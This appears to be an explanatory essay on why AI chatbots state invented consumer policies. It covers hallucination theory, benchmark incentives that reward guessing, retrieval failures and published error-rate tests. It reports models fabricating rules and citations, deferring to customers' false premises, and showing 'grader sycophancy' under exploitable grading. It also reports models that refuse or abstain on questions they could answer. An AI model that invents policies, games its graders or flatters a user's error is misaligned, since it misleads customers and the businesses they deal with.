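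Couch-Friedman warns that such bad advice can leave travellers worse off than the original problem did, and can even get them blacklisted by a company. She also says companies often ignore letters full of legal threats. She is well placed to know, but her cases are not a representative sample, because people write to an ombudsman after a company has turned them down, and she doesn't see the AI-drafted letters that win refunds.

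Restaurants receive such letters as well. *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts* (Barmann, 2026) relays interviews conducted in New York by the food site Grub Street. An executive at a restaurant group described seven-paragraph emails that complain about having to wait for a table and demand an explanation, a plan to prevent it from happening again and details of compensation. "I mean, we're talking about dinner," the executive said. When restaurants charge a cancellation fee, some customers reply with several legalistic pages questioning whether the fee is legal and demanding a refund.

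Those customers may have been right about the law. Barmann quotes no invented statute, and a restaurant manager is not a neutral judge of whether the restaurant's fee is lawful. The interviews are better evidence that disputing a fee now takes customers less effort and managers more. A customer who would once have grumbled and paid can now produce a legal argument in a minute, while the manager has to read all of it and check whether any of it is true. Confirming that a cited regulation doesn't exist can take longer than finding a real one.

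### Who is left with the cost

Jake Moffatt could recover money from Air Canada because the airline was responsible for the information on its own website. A customer with a screenshot of a discounted pizza in an AI Overview can prove what Google displayed, but can't hold Stefanina's to the price because the restaurant never promised it. The customer loses a few dollars and the time spent on the trip.

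The restaurant can refuse the deal and lose the customer's goodwill, or honour it and lose money. If a large pizza costs $8 more than a small one and 50 people ask for the deal, honouring it costs the restaurant $400, and the overview may keep showing the deal to others. "As a small business, we can't honor a Google AI special," Gannon told First Alert 4. Some of the people who came for the special presumably bought a pizza anyway, so the error may have brought in a little business, which a false report that the restaurant had closed would not.

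The dispute over the ring follows the same pattern. The jeweller had no part in Amanda's conversation with Claude, yet because of that conversation it faced an accusation of fraud and a hold on a $25,000 charge.

A business can in principle take legal action, and in May 2026 a Munich court ordered Google to stop repeating false claims about two publishers. But PPC Land points out that an injunction would cost a village bakery more than the harm it prevented. The businesses with the least to spend on lawyers may also be the most exposed, because assistants have less written about them to draw on.

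Google warns under its AI summaries that they may include mistakes. Christine Logel, a professor of social development studies at the University of Waterloo, told the CBC that relying on such tools is "kind of a buyer beware thing". This is reasonable advice for diners, who can phone the restaurant before setting out. But it doesn't help Herrfort, who had not asked Google anything and whose staff have to answer the calls if diners do phone.

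Google is best placed to change the answer, but it loses very little when a family eats somewhere else. Its incentive to improve comes mostly from the risk that people will stop believing its summaries. There are small signs of this among people affected by a wrong one. Bush now phones any business that Google lists as permanently closed to check.

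## Why does a model invent a rule instead of saying it does not know?

Some of the false answers in these cases had a source, such as the Illinois bakery's announcement, but others, like Cursor's one-device rule, apparently had none. An employee who doesn't know a shop's return period can ask someone, but a language model often supplies a number anyway. Kalai and colleagues, a team mostly from OpenAI, explain this in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text, which leads it to make up facts that rarely or never appeared in that text. Later training, which turns the model into a usable assistant, could remove this habit, but the tests developers use to judge their models reward guessing.

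### How imitating text produces false rules

The argument starts with judging whether a given statement is valid, which is easier than writing one. The statements could be about return policies, half of them true statements from the training text and half plausible falsehoods picked at random. A language model can sort them without extra training because it already gives each one a probability. A statement counts as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods, and as an error otherwise.

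Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that sorts badly must also write falsehoods:

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the chance that a statement the model writes is false. |V| is the number of valid statements, usually much smaller than |E| because there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is a weak measure of calibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and those statements' share of the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

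The 2 is easiest to see with a falsehood above the cut-off. It makes up 1/(2|E|) of the pool, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice that share. True statements below the cut-off lead to errors less directly. A calibrated model gives everything below the cut-off about as much total probability as it has in the training text. The true statements there account for little of that total, because there are few of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest goes to falsehoods.

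Sorting valid statements from false ones is easy when the valid ones follow a pattern, as correct spellings do. But if the boot shop's terms never appeared in the training text, there is no basis for telling whether "returns within 14 days" or "returns within 45 days" is correct. The sorting error rate can then approach a half and the bound can approach one, which means nearly every such rule the model states would be false.

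Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts a model has missed by counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training text, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose someone reads a million statements of shops' return policies, and 200,000 of them concern a shop that comes up only once. New shops are still turning up often, so about a fifth of the next statements should concern shops the reader has not yet met. A pretrained model's error rate on such facts should therefore be at least roughly 20%. This result doesn't imply that the model is wrong about the facts it saw once.

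The exact bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, subtracts three corrections from that 20%: δ; (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples; and 2/|E|, where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to a single question. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the last correction is about half a percentage point. But shops favour a few round numbers for return periods. If there are six common lengths, five are wrong, and the correction is 2/5, or 40 percentage points, which is more than the original 20%, so the bound guarantees nothing.

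But a full answer must also get the starting date, the form of refund and the postage right. With two options for each, that makes 48 possible policies, 47 of them wrong. With 100 million training examples and a δ of zero, the guaranteed error rate is about 14%.

Return windows are arbitrary facts, like birthdays, but they do not fit the theorem perfectly. The theorem assumes that each right answer is drawn at random from the options, independently of the others. Shops copy one another, so a guess of 30 days will often be right, which lowers the error rate.

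The analysis does not cover outdated terms. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the framework has no notion of truth and treats whatever the documents contain as fact. An outdated rule therefore does not count as an error, much as under Bang and colleagues' definition. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors but assumes that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates with real text.

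### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

None of this forces a finished chatbot to guess. Kalai and colleagues note that a simple program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and reply "I don't know" to everything else. Later training removes many common misconceptions, and the researchers blame the remaining guessing on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models.

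Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses AI graders to mark replies to real users out of ten, and under its guidelines an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a reply with factual errors.

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model is 40% sure that a shop allows 30 days, its expected score is 0.4 if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so it should answer. The same is true if it is only 4% sure. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold, t, deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer, and stating this rule in the question. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. At 40% confidence, the expected score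 for answering is now 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4, while abstaining still scores 0, so the model should abstain. At 75% confidence, both options have an expected score of 0, since 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty as 2, but *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, correctly gives 3.

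The right threshold depends on how much a wrong answer would hurt the user compared with how much a correct one would help. If a correct answer saves the boot buyer a phone call that she would pay $3 to avoid, and a wrong one loses her a $90 refund, the penalty should be 30 times the credit for a correct answer. The threshold is then 30/31, or about 97%. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely specify a threshold.

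A comparison of two OpenAI models shows how scoring on accuracy alone rewards guessing. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and did not answer the rest. On accuracy, o4-mini scores higher. If each right answer adds a point and each wrong answer subtracts one, o4-mini scores about −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

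Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple safeguard on four leading models of the time, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Judging from their scores, GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%, but its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. A developer who ranked models by accuracy would reject the safeguard. This is good evidence that the incentive to guess exists, but weaker evidence that it causes the guessing, because Kalai and colleagues did not train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

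### Objections and later tests

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation. They argue that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, can't detect when it lacks the facts. Because it has to produce a next word, it fills the gap with something coherent, and they argue that better scoring can't change that. They propose an outside check that compares each claim with a structured database and blocks the answer if the database doesn't support it. They report that this check stopped every false answer in their tests.

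A model that has to produce words can still abstain, because "I don't know" is also a string of words. GPT-5-mini gave no answer to 63% of the SimpleQA questions. Whether a model can abstain at the right times is a harder question, but GPT-5-mini's figures suggest that it can to some extent, since it made far fewer errors than o4-mini and its accuracy was less than five points lower. The comparison is rough because the two models may differ in other ways. Ackermann and Emanuilov's argument about the remedy is stronger, at least for shops, because a shop has its return policy in writing and checking an answer against it should be easy.

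*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews explanations of hallucination and includes a more sweeping objection. Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can agree with the truth on every possible question. But if only the true answer counts as agreement, "I don't know" presumably counts as a failure too. In that case, the proof gives no reason to expect that a model free to abstain will invent return periods.

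In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tried to separate the effect of incentives from that of ignorance by putting 900 questions about law, science and medicine to openly available models at successive stages of training. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% after pretraining to 56.7% after later training. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the models with later training, but not in the three models that had only been pretrained. This fits the incentive explanation, because an answer with sources looks better to a grader who doesn't check them.

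However, Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and it didn't. The models may instead have become better at following the instruction to give sources. Naboulsi concludes that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could prove the cause. The result is still a reason to be careful when asking an assistant to cite the regulation that entitles you to a refund, though Naboulsi did not test consumer questions.

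It is also doubtful whether models act on a scoring rule they are given. The four models Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the stated penalty rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, ran a stricter test on 12 versions of small open models. With a stated threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised this to 91%. The added line affected abstention far more than the threshold did. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 points, although a higher threshold should increase it. The models also abstained too much, since they got 35% to 61% of the questions right when they had to answer. New York's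 chatbot similarly declined questions it should have been able to handle.

Moon also trained one model to abstain when its chance of being right was below the stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, the model answered only 1% of questions, but it answered more than 93% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question. A company that adds its own instructions to a model's prompt could undo such training without noticing, though larger commercial models may be less sensitive to such additions. Moon's results don't settle whether scoring causes guessing, but they make it less likely that stating a penalty would be enough to stop it.

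### How retrieval fails, step by step

Retrieval should help, because the model no longer depends on what it learned in training. But Kalai and colleagues point out that simple right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful. Naboulsi cites fabrication rates of 17% to 33% for commercial legal research tools, which search a database of cases before they answer.

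A retrieval system reads the question, searches, chooses passages and writes the answer. A question about a lost parcel shows how each step can go wrong. The US Postal Service (USPS) sets different deadlines for different services. USPS's *609 Filing Indemnity Claims for Loss or Damage* gave these among others in January 2026, all counted from the date of mailing:

| Lost item | Earliest claim | Latest claim |
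|---|---|---|
| Insured mail, including Priority Mail | 6 days | 60 days |
| Priority Mail Express | 7 days | 60 days |
| Registered Mail | 15 days | 60 days |
| Priority Mail Express Military Service | 21 days | 180 days |
| Insured mail, military or diplomatic address overseas | 45 days | 1 year |
| The same, by surface mail only | 75 days | 1 year |

Suppose a woman sends her brother an insured parcel by Priority Mail to an APO address (a US military address overseas). After 70 days it has not arrived, and she asks a chatbot whether it is too late to claim. It is not too late, because she can claim from day 45 until a year after mailing. The wrong answers below are made up for illustration.

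The software may condense her question into a few search terms. If it keeps "insured", "lost" and "Priority Mail" but drops "APO", the chatbot may tell her, "Claims close 60 days after mailing, so you are too late." That deadline applies to ordinary domestic parcels, not to those sent to APO addresses. She could get the same wrong answer if she wrote only that her brother was in Germany. A careful clerk would ask what kind of address it was. Kalai and colleagues leave such cases out of their analysis because nobody can judge the answer without information missing from the question.

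A chatbot that searches for the answer may find a private courier's page about lost parcels, which uses much the same words as the USPS page. It could then present the courier's real rule as if it were USPS's, replying, "You must report the loss within 30 days." An old copy of the right page is harder to catch. The USPS entry for insured mail to overseas military addresses is marked 3 November 2025, apparently the date of its latest revision, so a copy saved that summer may give different terms. A forum post may match her question better than any official page because its writer had the same problem. If the writer claimed that USPS always pays if you keep the receipt, the chatbot may reply, "USPS accepts late claims with a receipt."

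The software typically cuts long help pages into passages, and it can pick the wrong one. For a question about Priority Mail to a military address, it might choose the similar-looking row for Priority Mail Express Military Service and answer, "You have 180 days." The customer who asked would still claim in time, but someone who relied on that answer on day 200 would give up a valid claim. Footnotes can also get separated from their tables. The 6-day minimum for insured mail covers only claims made on the USPS website or by post, and businesses that file claims in bulk through its business portal should wait 15 days.

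Even with the right rows in its input, the model may drop the exception when it writes the answer and say, "Lost insured mail must be claimed within 60 days." Six of the nine rows in the full USPS chart end at 60 days, so this sentence fits the general pattern. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) lists several errors that arise at this step, including missing details, misread passages, and reliance on training when the model should use the retrieved documents. The model could also copy a true sentence about a different problem. If the parcel had arrived damaged, she would have had to claim within 60 days of mailing, because USPS does not extend that deadline for damaged military mail.

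Sometimes no page covers the case. Suppose she missed the one-year deadline because she was in hospital. The USPS claims rules contain no extension for illness. *RARE* (2025) sets a standard for reliable retrieval systems, under which a system should say that it has no answer when neither the model nor the retrieved pages can supply one. The chatbot should therefore tell her that it found no such extension and refer her to USPS. It might instead invent a policy, such as "USPS grants a 30-day medical extension if you enclose a doctor's letter." The number sounds right, perhaps because USPS gives customers 30 days to appeal a refused claim.

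### Agreeing with a false premise

A model can also give a false answer when it has the right rule. Suppose the boot buyer asks, "Since I have 45 days to return sale boots, do I need the original box?" The model answers that she should include the box without correcting her figure of 45 days, though it might have given the correct limit, 14 days, if she had asked how long she had.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* treats this as a separate cause of hallucination and traces it to training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they rate highly. Sharma and colleagues found that raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A rater who believed the 45-day figure might well mark down a reply that corrected it.

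*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tries to measure such agreement by using a language model as a grader. The grader first decides whether a user's claim is valid, then sorts the reply into one of seven types, from strong challenge to explicit validation. If the claim needed correcting and the reply didn't challenge it, the reply counts as "inappropriate agreement". Strongly challenging a valid claim counts as a different error, so a chatbot can't do well simply by contradicting everyone. The grader matched the judgments of five experts on 92.9% of the items in a held-out set, so it is fairly reliable.

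One of the seven types, implicit validation, is especially relevant to shops. The advice about the box never mentions 45 days and may even be correct. Software that compared each statement in the reply with the shop's terms would find nothing false, yet the buyer would become more confident in a rule that doesn't exist.

Some evidence also suggests that training can teach a model to please whoever is judging it. Qi and colleagues (2026), whose work Naboulsi describes, trained a model on 80 tasks they chose because the grading could be exploited. They flagged "grader sycophancy" in the model's reasoning in 27% of episodes. Because they chose tasks likely to bring out such behaviour, and because a grader is not a customer, the figure doesn't measure how often a support chatbot gives way to a shopper.

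A single conversation rarely shows whether a model didn't know the rule or knew it but went along with the customer's false premise. Either could explain Claude's verdict in the ring dispute. A tester can tell them apart by asking the same question with and without the premise. If the model answers 14 days to the neutral question but accepts 45 when the customer assumes it, the model knows the rule and is deferring to the customer. Teaching it to abstain when unsure would then help little, because it needs to correct the customer.

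## How often are chatbots wrong on consumer questions?

Published failure rates for general assistants run from 9% to 86%, though the 86% figure isn't an error rate. Much of the difference comes from what the testers counted. A tester who fails any answer that omits a deadline will find far more errors than one who checks a single fact.

### Everyday questions from Which?

In September 2025 Which?, a British consumer organization, asked six AI tools 40 common questions about money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. Google showed an AI Overview for only 28 of them, so Which? had 228 answers to review. Its experts, who included staff from its money and legal helplines, marked each answer for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which includes advising people to see a professional. Which? combined the marks into a score for each tool.

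ChatGPT scored 64%, but the score covered how clear and specific its answers were and whether they included warnings, as well as their accuracy, so it doesn't mean that 36% of them were wrong.

In another test in 2026, Which? put 15 personal finance questions to the free versions of five tools. It awarded up to 20 marks on each of five criteria and gave the accuracy marks separately.

| Tool | Overall score, 2025 | Overall score, 2026 | Accuracy score, 2026 |
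|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% | 58% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% | 63% | 61% |
| Gemini | 69% | 68% | 67% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% | 66% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 55% | not tested | not tested |

The last column also shows average marks, not the share of answers that were right. A tool could score 58% with every answer slightly more than half right, or with most answers perfect and the rest badly wrong. All five tools scored lower overall in 2026, but Which? had changed the questions and the criteria, so the lower scores are no evidence that the tools got worse.

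The individual errors are more informative than the scores. In 2025 Which? asked chatbots, "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" ISAs are tax-free British savings accounts, and the allowance was £20,000. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* reports that Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure, while ChatGPT and Copilot accepted it and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax authority's rules. This is the false-premise error in a realistic setting, though Which? planted the wrong figure. It included one question with a deliberate mistake or garbled wording in each of the four subject areas.

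Other errors came from ordinary questions. ChatGPT said travel insurance was mandatory for visits to the Schengen states, the European countries that share a common border policy. The law requires it only of people travelling on a visa, and Which? says UK residents don't need one. Google's AI Overview and Meta AI said customers with slow broadband could leave any contract without a penalty, but that right exists only with providers that have signed a voluntary code.

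Copilot wrongly said that passengers whose flights were cancelled or delayed were always entitled to a full refund. But most of the flight errors favoured the airlines. Laughlin reports that all the tools suggested an airline owes compensation only if the disruption was its fault. To avoid paying, the airline has to prove that extraordinary circumstances were to blame, and even then it may still owe money if it could reasonably have got the passenger there on time. Errors that discourage people from claiming rarely lead to complaints, so testing is one of the few ways to find them.

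The 2026 Which? test found examples of three of the five ways a chatbot can get a return period wrong. ChatGPT recommended a savings product that didn't exist. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. When Which? asked about travel insurance for existing medical conditions without mentioning the UK, ChatGPT and Gemini said that insurers look back 60 to 180 days. British insurers generally want to know about conditions from at least the past two to five years, so a traveller who followed this advice could leave out a condition and have a claim refused.

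The tools did better on questions whose answers are easy to find online. All five gave fairly accurate explanations of equity release, which lets older homeowners borrow against their homes or sell part of them.

The companies mostly replied that users should check the answers. After the 2025 test, Google pointed to the reminders in its Gemini app, Microsoft to Copilot's links, and OpenAI to ChatGPT's search tool. Meta did not comment. Perplexity's email bot sent Laughlin an email saying the message had been passed on, but no further reply came.

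Google objected in 2026 that 15 queries were not a representative sample. That is a fair criticism of the scores, because if a single answer went from full marks for accuracy to none, a tool's accuracy score would fall by almost seven points, and only nine points separate the best tool from the worst. But the outdated tax rates were wrong regardless of the sample size. OpenAI said that ChatGPT gave different results in its own tests with search switched on. That is plausible, but Which? had noted in 2025 that tools often leave web search off by default, and a user who doesn't know this may get the worse answer.

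### The same question on another day

Both Which? tests were snapshots, so they can't show whether a tool that got a question wrong would have got it right the next day. If a chatbot gives the correct refund rule four days out of five, a tester who asks once will probably record it as correct, but one customer in five will still get the wrong rule.

Full Fact repeated its questions daily for ten weeks partly for this reason. It judged the chatbots on factual accuracy and on whether they showed their sources and uncertainty, kept up with changes, gave consistent answers and treated civic questions fairly. It found a few clear inconsistencies, as well as the outdated figures and the rules applied to the wrong part of the UK. One model that had been giving a coherent answer abandoned it altogether. But no model repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions, and Full Fact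 calls the overall picture "mixed". Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* also mentions an earlier trial in which chatbots made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims.

The Open Data Institute also found "extremely high variance" in the quality of answers from every model it tested on British government information, with a long tail that it took as a sign of unreliability. When researchers gave the models example answers to follow, the replies became shorter and less accurate. This could matter to a company that puts sample replies in its chatbot's instructions, although the institute did not test company chatbots.

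### The 57% failure rate on money questions

In September 2026, news reports said that AI models got 57% of financial questions wrong. The figure comes from *Artificial Authority* (2026), a study by the British firm Saturn, which put 121 questions to 18 models. These included free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. Saturn asked each question five times and assessed more than 10,000 answers, according to Randall's *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (2026). The 57% figure excludes one model that its maker had since retired.

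Saturn passed an answer only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. An answer that stated a tax allowance correctly but left out a required deadline would fail. This strictness is defensible, because a missing deadline can harm someone as much as a false one, but it means that many of the failed answers contained no false statement.

In Randall's partial breakdown of the failures, 18.4% left out a required figure, limit or deadline, 37.1% were incomplete in other ways, 6.1% contained fabricated rules, and 2.3% gave out-of-date guidance. If Saturn assigned each failure to one category, about 32% of all answers failed because they were incomplete and about 25% failed for other reasons, including about 3.5% that contained fabricated rules.

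That last figure is the closest any of these tests comes to a rate of invented policies. It is far below 57%, but still high for errors of this kind. *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 金融界, relays two examples from the Financial Times. One model's answer included a nonexistent rule that people can stop repaying student loans by moving overseas. Claude Haiku 4.5's incorrect explanation of a pension tax rule could have left someone with a £17,500 bill.

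Chatbots passed on 54% of answers to general questions that needed no calculation, but only 12% of answers to questions that combined several tax rules and precise figures. Saturn has a commercial interest in the result because it sells AI software to more than 750 financial advice firms, which gain if people decide that a general assistant can't replace an adviser.

A university study described by MIT Sloan had more favorable results, but it measured the quality of financial advice. The researchers had 1,000 adults write requests for advice on spending and investing, gave these to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 or Gemini, and compared the responses with a model of good financial decisions over a lifetime. The advice was broadly sensible: save while working, hold diversified stock funds and reduce the share in stocks after 45. It was weaker on adjusting to shocks such as unemployment. A chatbot can give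 good financial advice and still misstate an arbitrary fact, such as the rule on student loans.

### What Product.ai's 86% counts

Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims against evidence, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity 220 questions about products such as laptops, mattresses and sunscreen. It asked the free and paid versions of each chatbot every question five times, which gave 8,794 answers. According to The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026), 86% of the questions produced a "repeatable factual conflict", and these conflicts included contradictory prices, disagreements about specifications and old products presented as current. Because this figure is a share of questions, not of answers, it doesn't support the claim by Cawley (2026), in *Study*, that AI models are "wrong 86% of the time" on shopping questions.

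The 86% is therefore a share of questions, not of answers. Each question went to eight services, and one wrong answer can conflict with seven correct ones. If each service had a 20% chance of getting a detail wrong, independently of the others, at least one would be wrong on 83% of the questions. The count can also miss errors, because services that all repeat the same false price don't contradict one another.

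The study's price checks come closer to an error rate. Product.ai could check 913 answers about prices, and 85% matched the current listed price, so about one in seven was wrong. The median error among the wrong prices was $300, which is often enough to change a decision to buy. Product.ai has an interest in this finding too, since its business depends on people wanting product claims checked.

### Prices that shops never posted

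BeSeenByAI, which sells services that help businesses appear in AI answers, tested whether assistants would decline to give a price when a brand's website didn't list one. It found 136 such websites and asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, with web search switched on, how much each brand cost. The assistants gave a price in 78.5% of their answers, according to The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026). For 50 pages that did show a price, they gave one in 96.7% of their answers.

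The assistants evidently declined to give a price somewhat more often when the site listed none, but still only about a fifth of the time. The other answers weren't necessarily false, because a review site may have the right price even if the company doesn't publish it. An assistant that finds that price helps the customer.

The assistants gave different numbers on 38 sites, or 39.2% of those where the researchers could compare answers, which implies that about 97 were comparable. A hand-check showed that in 17 cases the assistants were describing different plans or billing periods. In four the figures were effectively the same, and one was the researchers' own mistake. Ten involved a wrong number for the right company, and six involved a different business with the same name. Clear errors therefore affected 16 of about 97 sites, or about one in six. The researchers would have missed any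 false price on which the assistants agreed. The test was small and run only once, but it suggests that the mix-up over Anna Mae's in Ontario was not an isolated case.

General benchmarks such as SimpleQA already count unanswered questions separately from wrong answers. A shopping test that did the same would need to mark each stated price as right or wrong, and each refusal as sensible or unnecessary.

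### How often AI Overviews are right

Google's AI Overviews have 2.5 billion users a month, according to a Google figure that Full Fact cites. The New York Times asked the AI company Oumi to test their accuracy on SimpleQA's short factual questions. According to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times article, 85% of the overviews were correct in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions. The share rose to 91% in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3.

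In the study described in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), software searched Google for each question, took a screenshot of the overview and collected the passages it cited. GPT-5 then judged whether the overview answered the question correctly, and Oumi's own model judged whether the cited passages supported each claim. People checked a small sample of these judgments.

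Oumi could assess 1,609 overviews from the second round in this way. Of these, 39% were correct and fully supported by their sources, 52% were correct but included at least one unsupported claim, and 9% were wrong. An unsupported claim may still be true. It may be common knowledge, or Google may have drawn on text it didn't cite. But users can't confirm it by following the links.

Support for the answers seems to have worsened as accuracy improved. Webb compares 158 questions for which Oumi had usable overviews in both rounds. The share of overviews that were correct but not fully supported rose from 37% to 56%. Webb's figures show that these are shares of all 158 overviews, although the Times reports them as shares of the correct answers. Among correct answers, the share rose from about 42% to 60%. The sample is small, but a change this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

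An answer can also be wrong even when it links to the right page. When someone asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the overview linked to the organization's website, which lists him, but said there was no record of his induction.

Google called the study flawed because SimpleQA contains errors and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching". Webb replies to the first point that Gemini models score within about three points of their SimpleQA results on a corrected version of the test that Google made. The second objection is stronger. SimpleQA asks about settled facts, such as the year a museum opened, so 91% could be too high for questions about policies, which change. It could also be too low, since SimpleQA is meant to be hard and many customers ask easy questions.

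For the same reason, the estimate in the Times that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour is hard to trust. It applies the test's error rate to all of Google's 5 trillion searches a year, but many searches produce no overview. Which? found this with 12 of its 40 questions.

### Tests for company chatbots

None of these studies tested a company's own chatbot, which is usually given the company's rules. The best-known tests of that situation are the tau-bench family. In these tests, a model plays a customer service agent for an airline, a retailer or a telephone company and deals with a simulated customer. It gets the company's written policy and tools for looking up and changing records. The current version, *τ²-bench*, includes tasks that the agent should carry out and others that it must refuse because the policy forbids them (*PolicyGuide*, 2026).

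Researchers usually run each task several times. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, reports two measures for up to four attempts. Pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds, and pass^4 is the chance that all four do. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time and the attempts are independent, its pass@4 is 99.8% but its pass^4 is only 41%. Pass^4 is more relevant to a business, because a correct answer to one customer doesn't help another who gets a false one.

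Even a perfect score wouldn't rule out invented policies. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) uses 50 of the airline cases and keeps the original scoring. The agent succeeds if the reservations database ends up in exactly the right state and the agent has told the customer every fact the case requires. A language model also judges whether the agent followed the policy, but this judgment doesn't count toward the score. Suppose a customer asks to cancel a ticket that the policy says can't be cancelled. The agent correctly refuses, then falsely tells her she can claim a refund by post within 90 days. The database is unchanged, as it should be, so the agent could pass despite inventing a policy much like the one that misled Jake Moffatt.

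*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the airline and retail tasks to audit what an agent did separately from what it said about the policy. An agent that correctly refused a refund but made up the reason would pass the check on its actions and fail the check on its statements. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists violations that a shop would care about, such as refunding more than the customer paid or making an unauthorized exception after an emotional appeal. These are all actions, so checking for them would catch a refund that the policy doesn't allow, but not necessarily a false statement about when refunds are available.

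### Free, paid and newer models

Newer models seem to make fewer errors. Oumi's two rounds suggest this, and 金融界 reports that newer models generally did better than older ones in Saturn's test. The improvement is uneven, since the accuracy of AI Overviews rose while support for their claims fell.

People who pay also get better answers on average. In Saturn's test, free models failed 63% of the time and paid models failed 49% of the time. The best free model, a version of ChatGPT-5.6, failed 56% of the time. The best model overall, Claude Opus 5 in its reasoning mode, failed 39% of the time overall and 67% of the time on hard questions.

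How much a paid plan helps depends on the chatbot. Product.ai counted "costly errors", a category that The News International doesn't define. Claude's rate fell from 44% on the free tier to 21% on the paid one, while Gemini's fell only from 56% to 54%. The figures for free Gemini may be out of date, because free accounts lost access to the stronger models after Saturn and Product.ai published their results.

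### The missing figure

None of these tests measures the share of a shop's customer chats that would contain a false policy, which the shop would want to know before adopting a chatbot. Testers often choose questions because they are difficult, and customers ask a different mix. Suppose 90% of customers ask where their parcel is, and the chatbot states a false policy in 0.5% of those chats. The other 10% ask about exceptions and are given a false policy 20% of the time. The overall rate would be about 2.5%, but a tester who asked only about exceptions would report 20%.

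New York's chatbot provides the closest thing to an error rate from real use. The auditors' range, which relied on the city's disputed grading, implies that 7% to 15% of its answers were inaccurate, though not every inaccurate answer contains a false rule.

A company with chat logs could estimate its own error rate by having an employee who knows the rules read a random sample of chats and mark every false statement about policy. If 2% of all chats contained such a statement, a sample of 1,000 would include about 20 of them, enough to estimate the rate at between roughly 1% and 3%. At two minutes a chat, the work would take about 33 hours.

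## Why is a fluent answer taken for knowledge?

Suppose the boot buyer phones the shop instead of asking its chatbot. If the clerk says at once that she has 45 days from delivery to return the boots unworn for a full refund, she has reason to think he knows the rule. If he pauses and says, "Um, forty-five days?", she will probably ask him to check. The chatbot can give a prompt, complete answer even without the shop's terms.

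People hesitate more when they are unsure, and listeners notice. *Speech Disfluencies and Hand Gestures as Metacognitive Cues* cites earlier research in which speakers said "uh" and "um" when they doubted their answers. In *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, Brennan and Williams (1995) played people recorded answers to general knowledge questions and asked them to judge whether the speaker knew the answer. Long delays and a rising intonation lowered the ratings. The researchers then edited the recordings, and answers that came after one second still got higher ratings than answers that came after five.

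*Cues to Lying May be Deceptive* describes a game in which listeners took pauses as a sign of lying, although speakers who paused were more likely to be telling the truth. But lying is different from not knowing, and customers usually worry more about whether a clerk knows the answer than whether he is honest.

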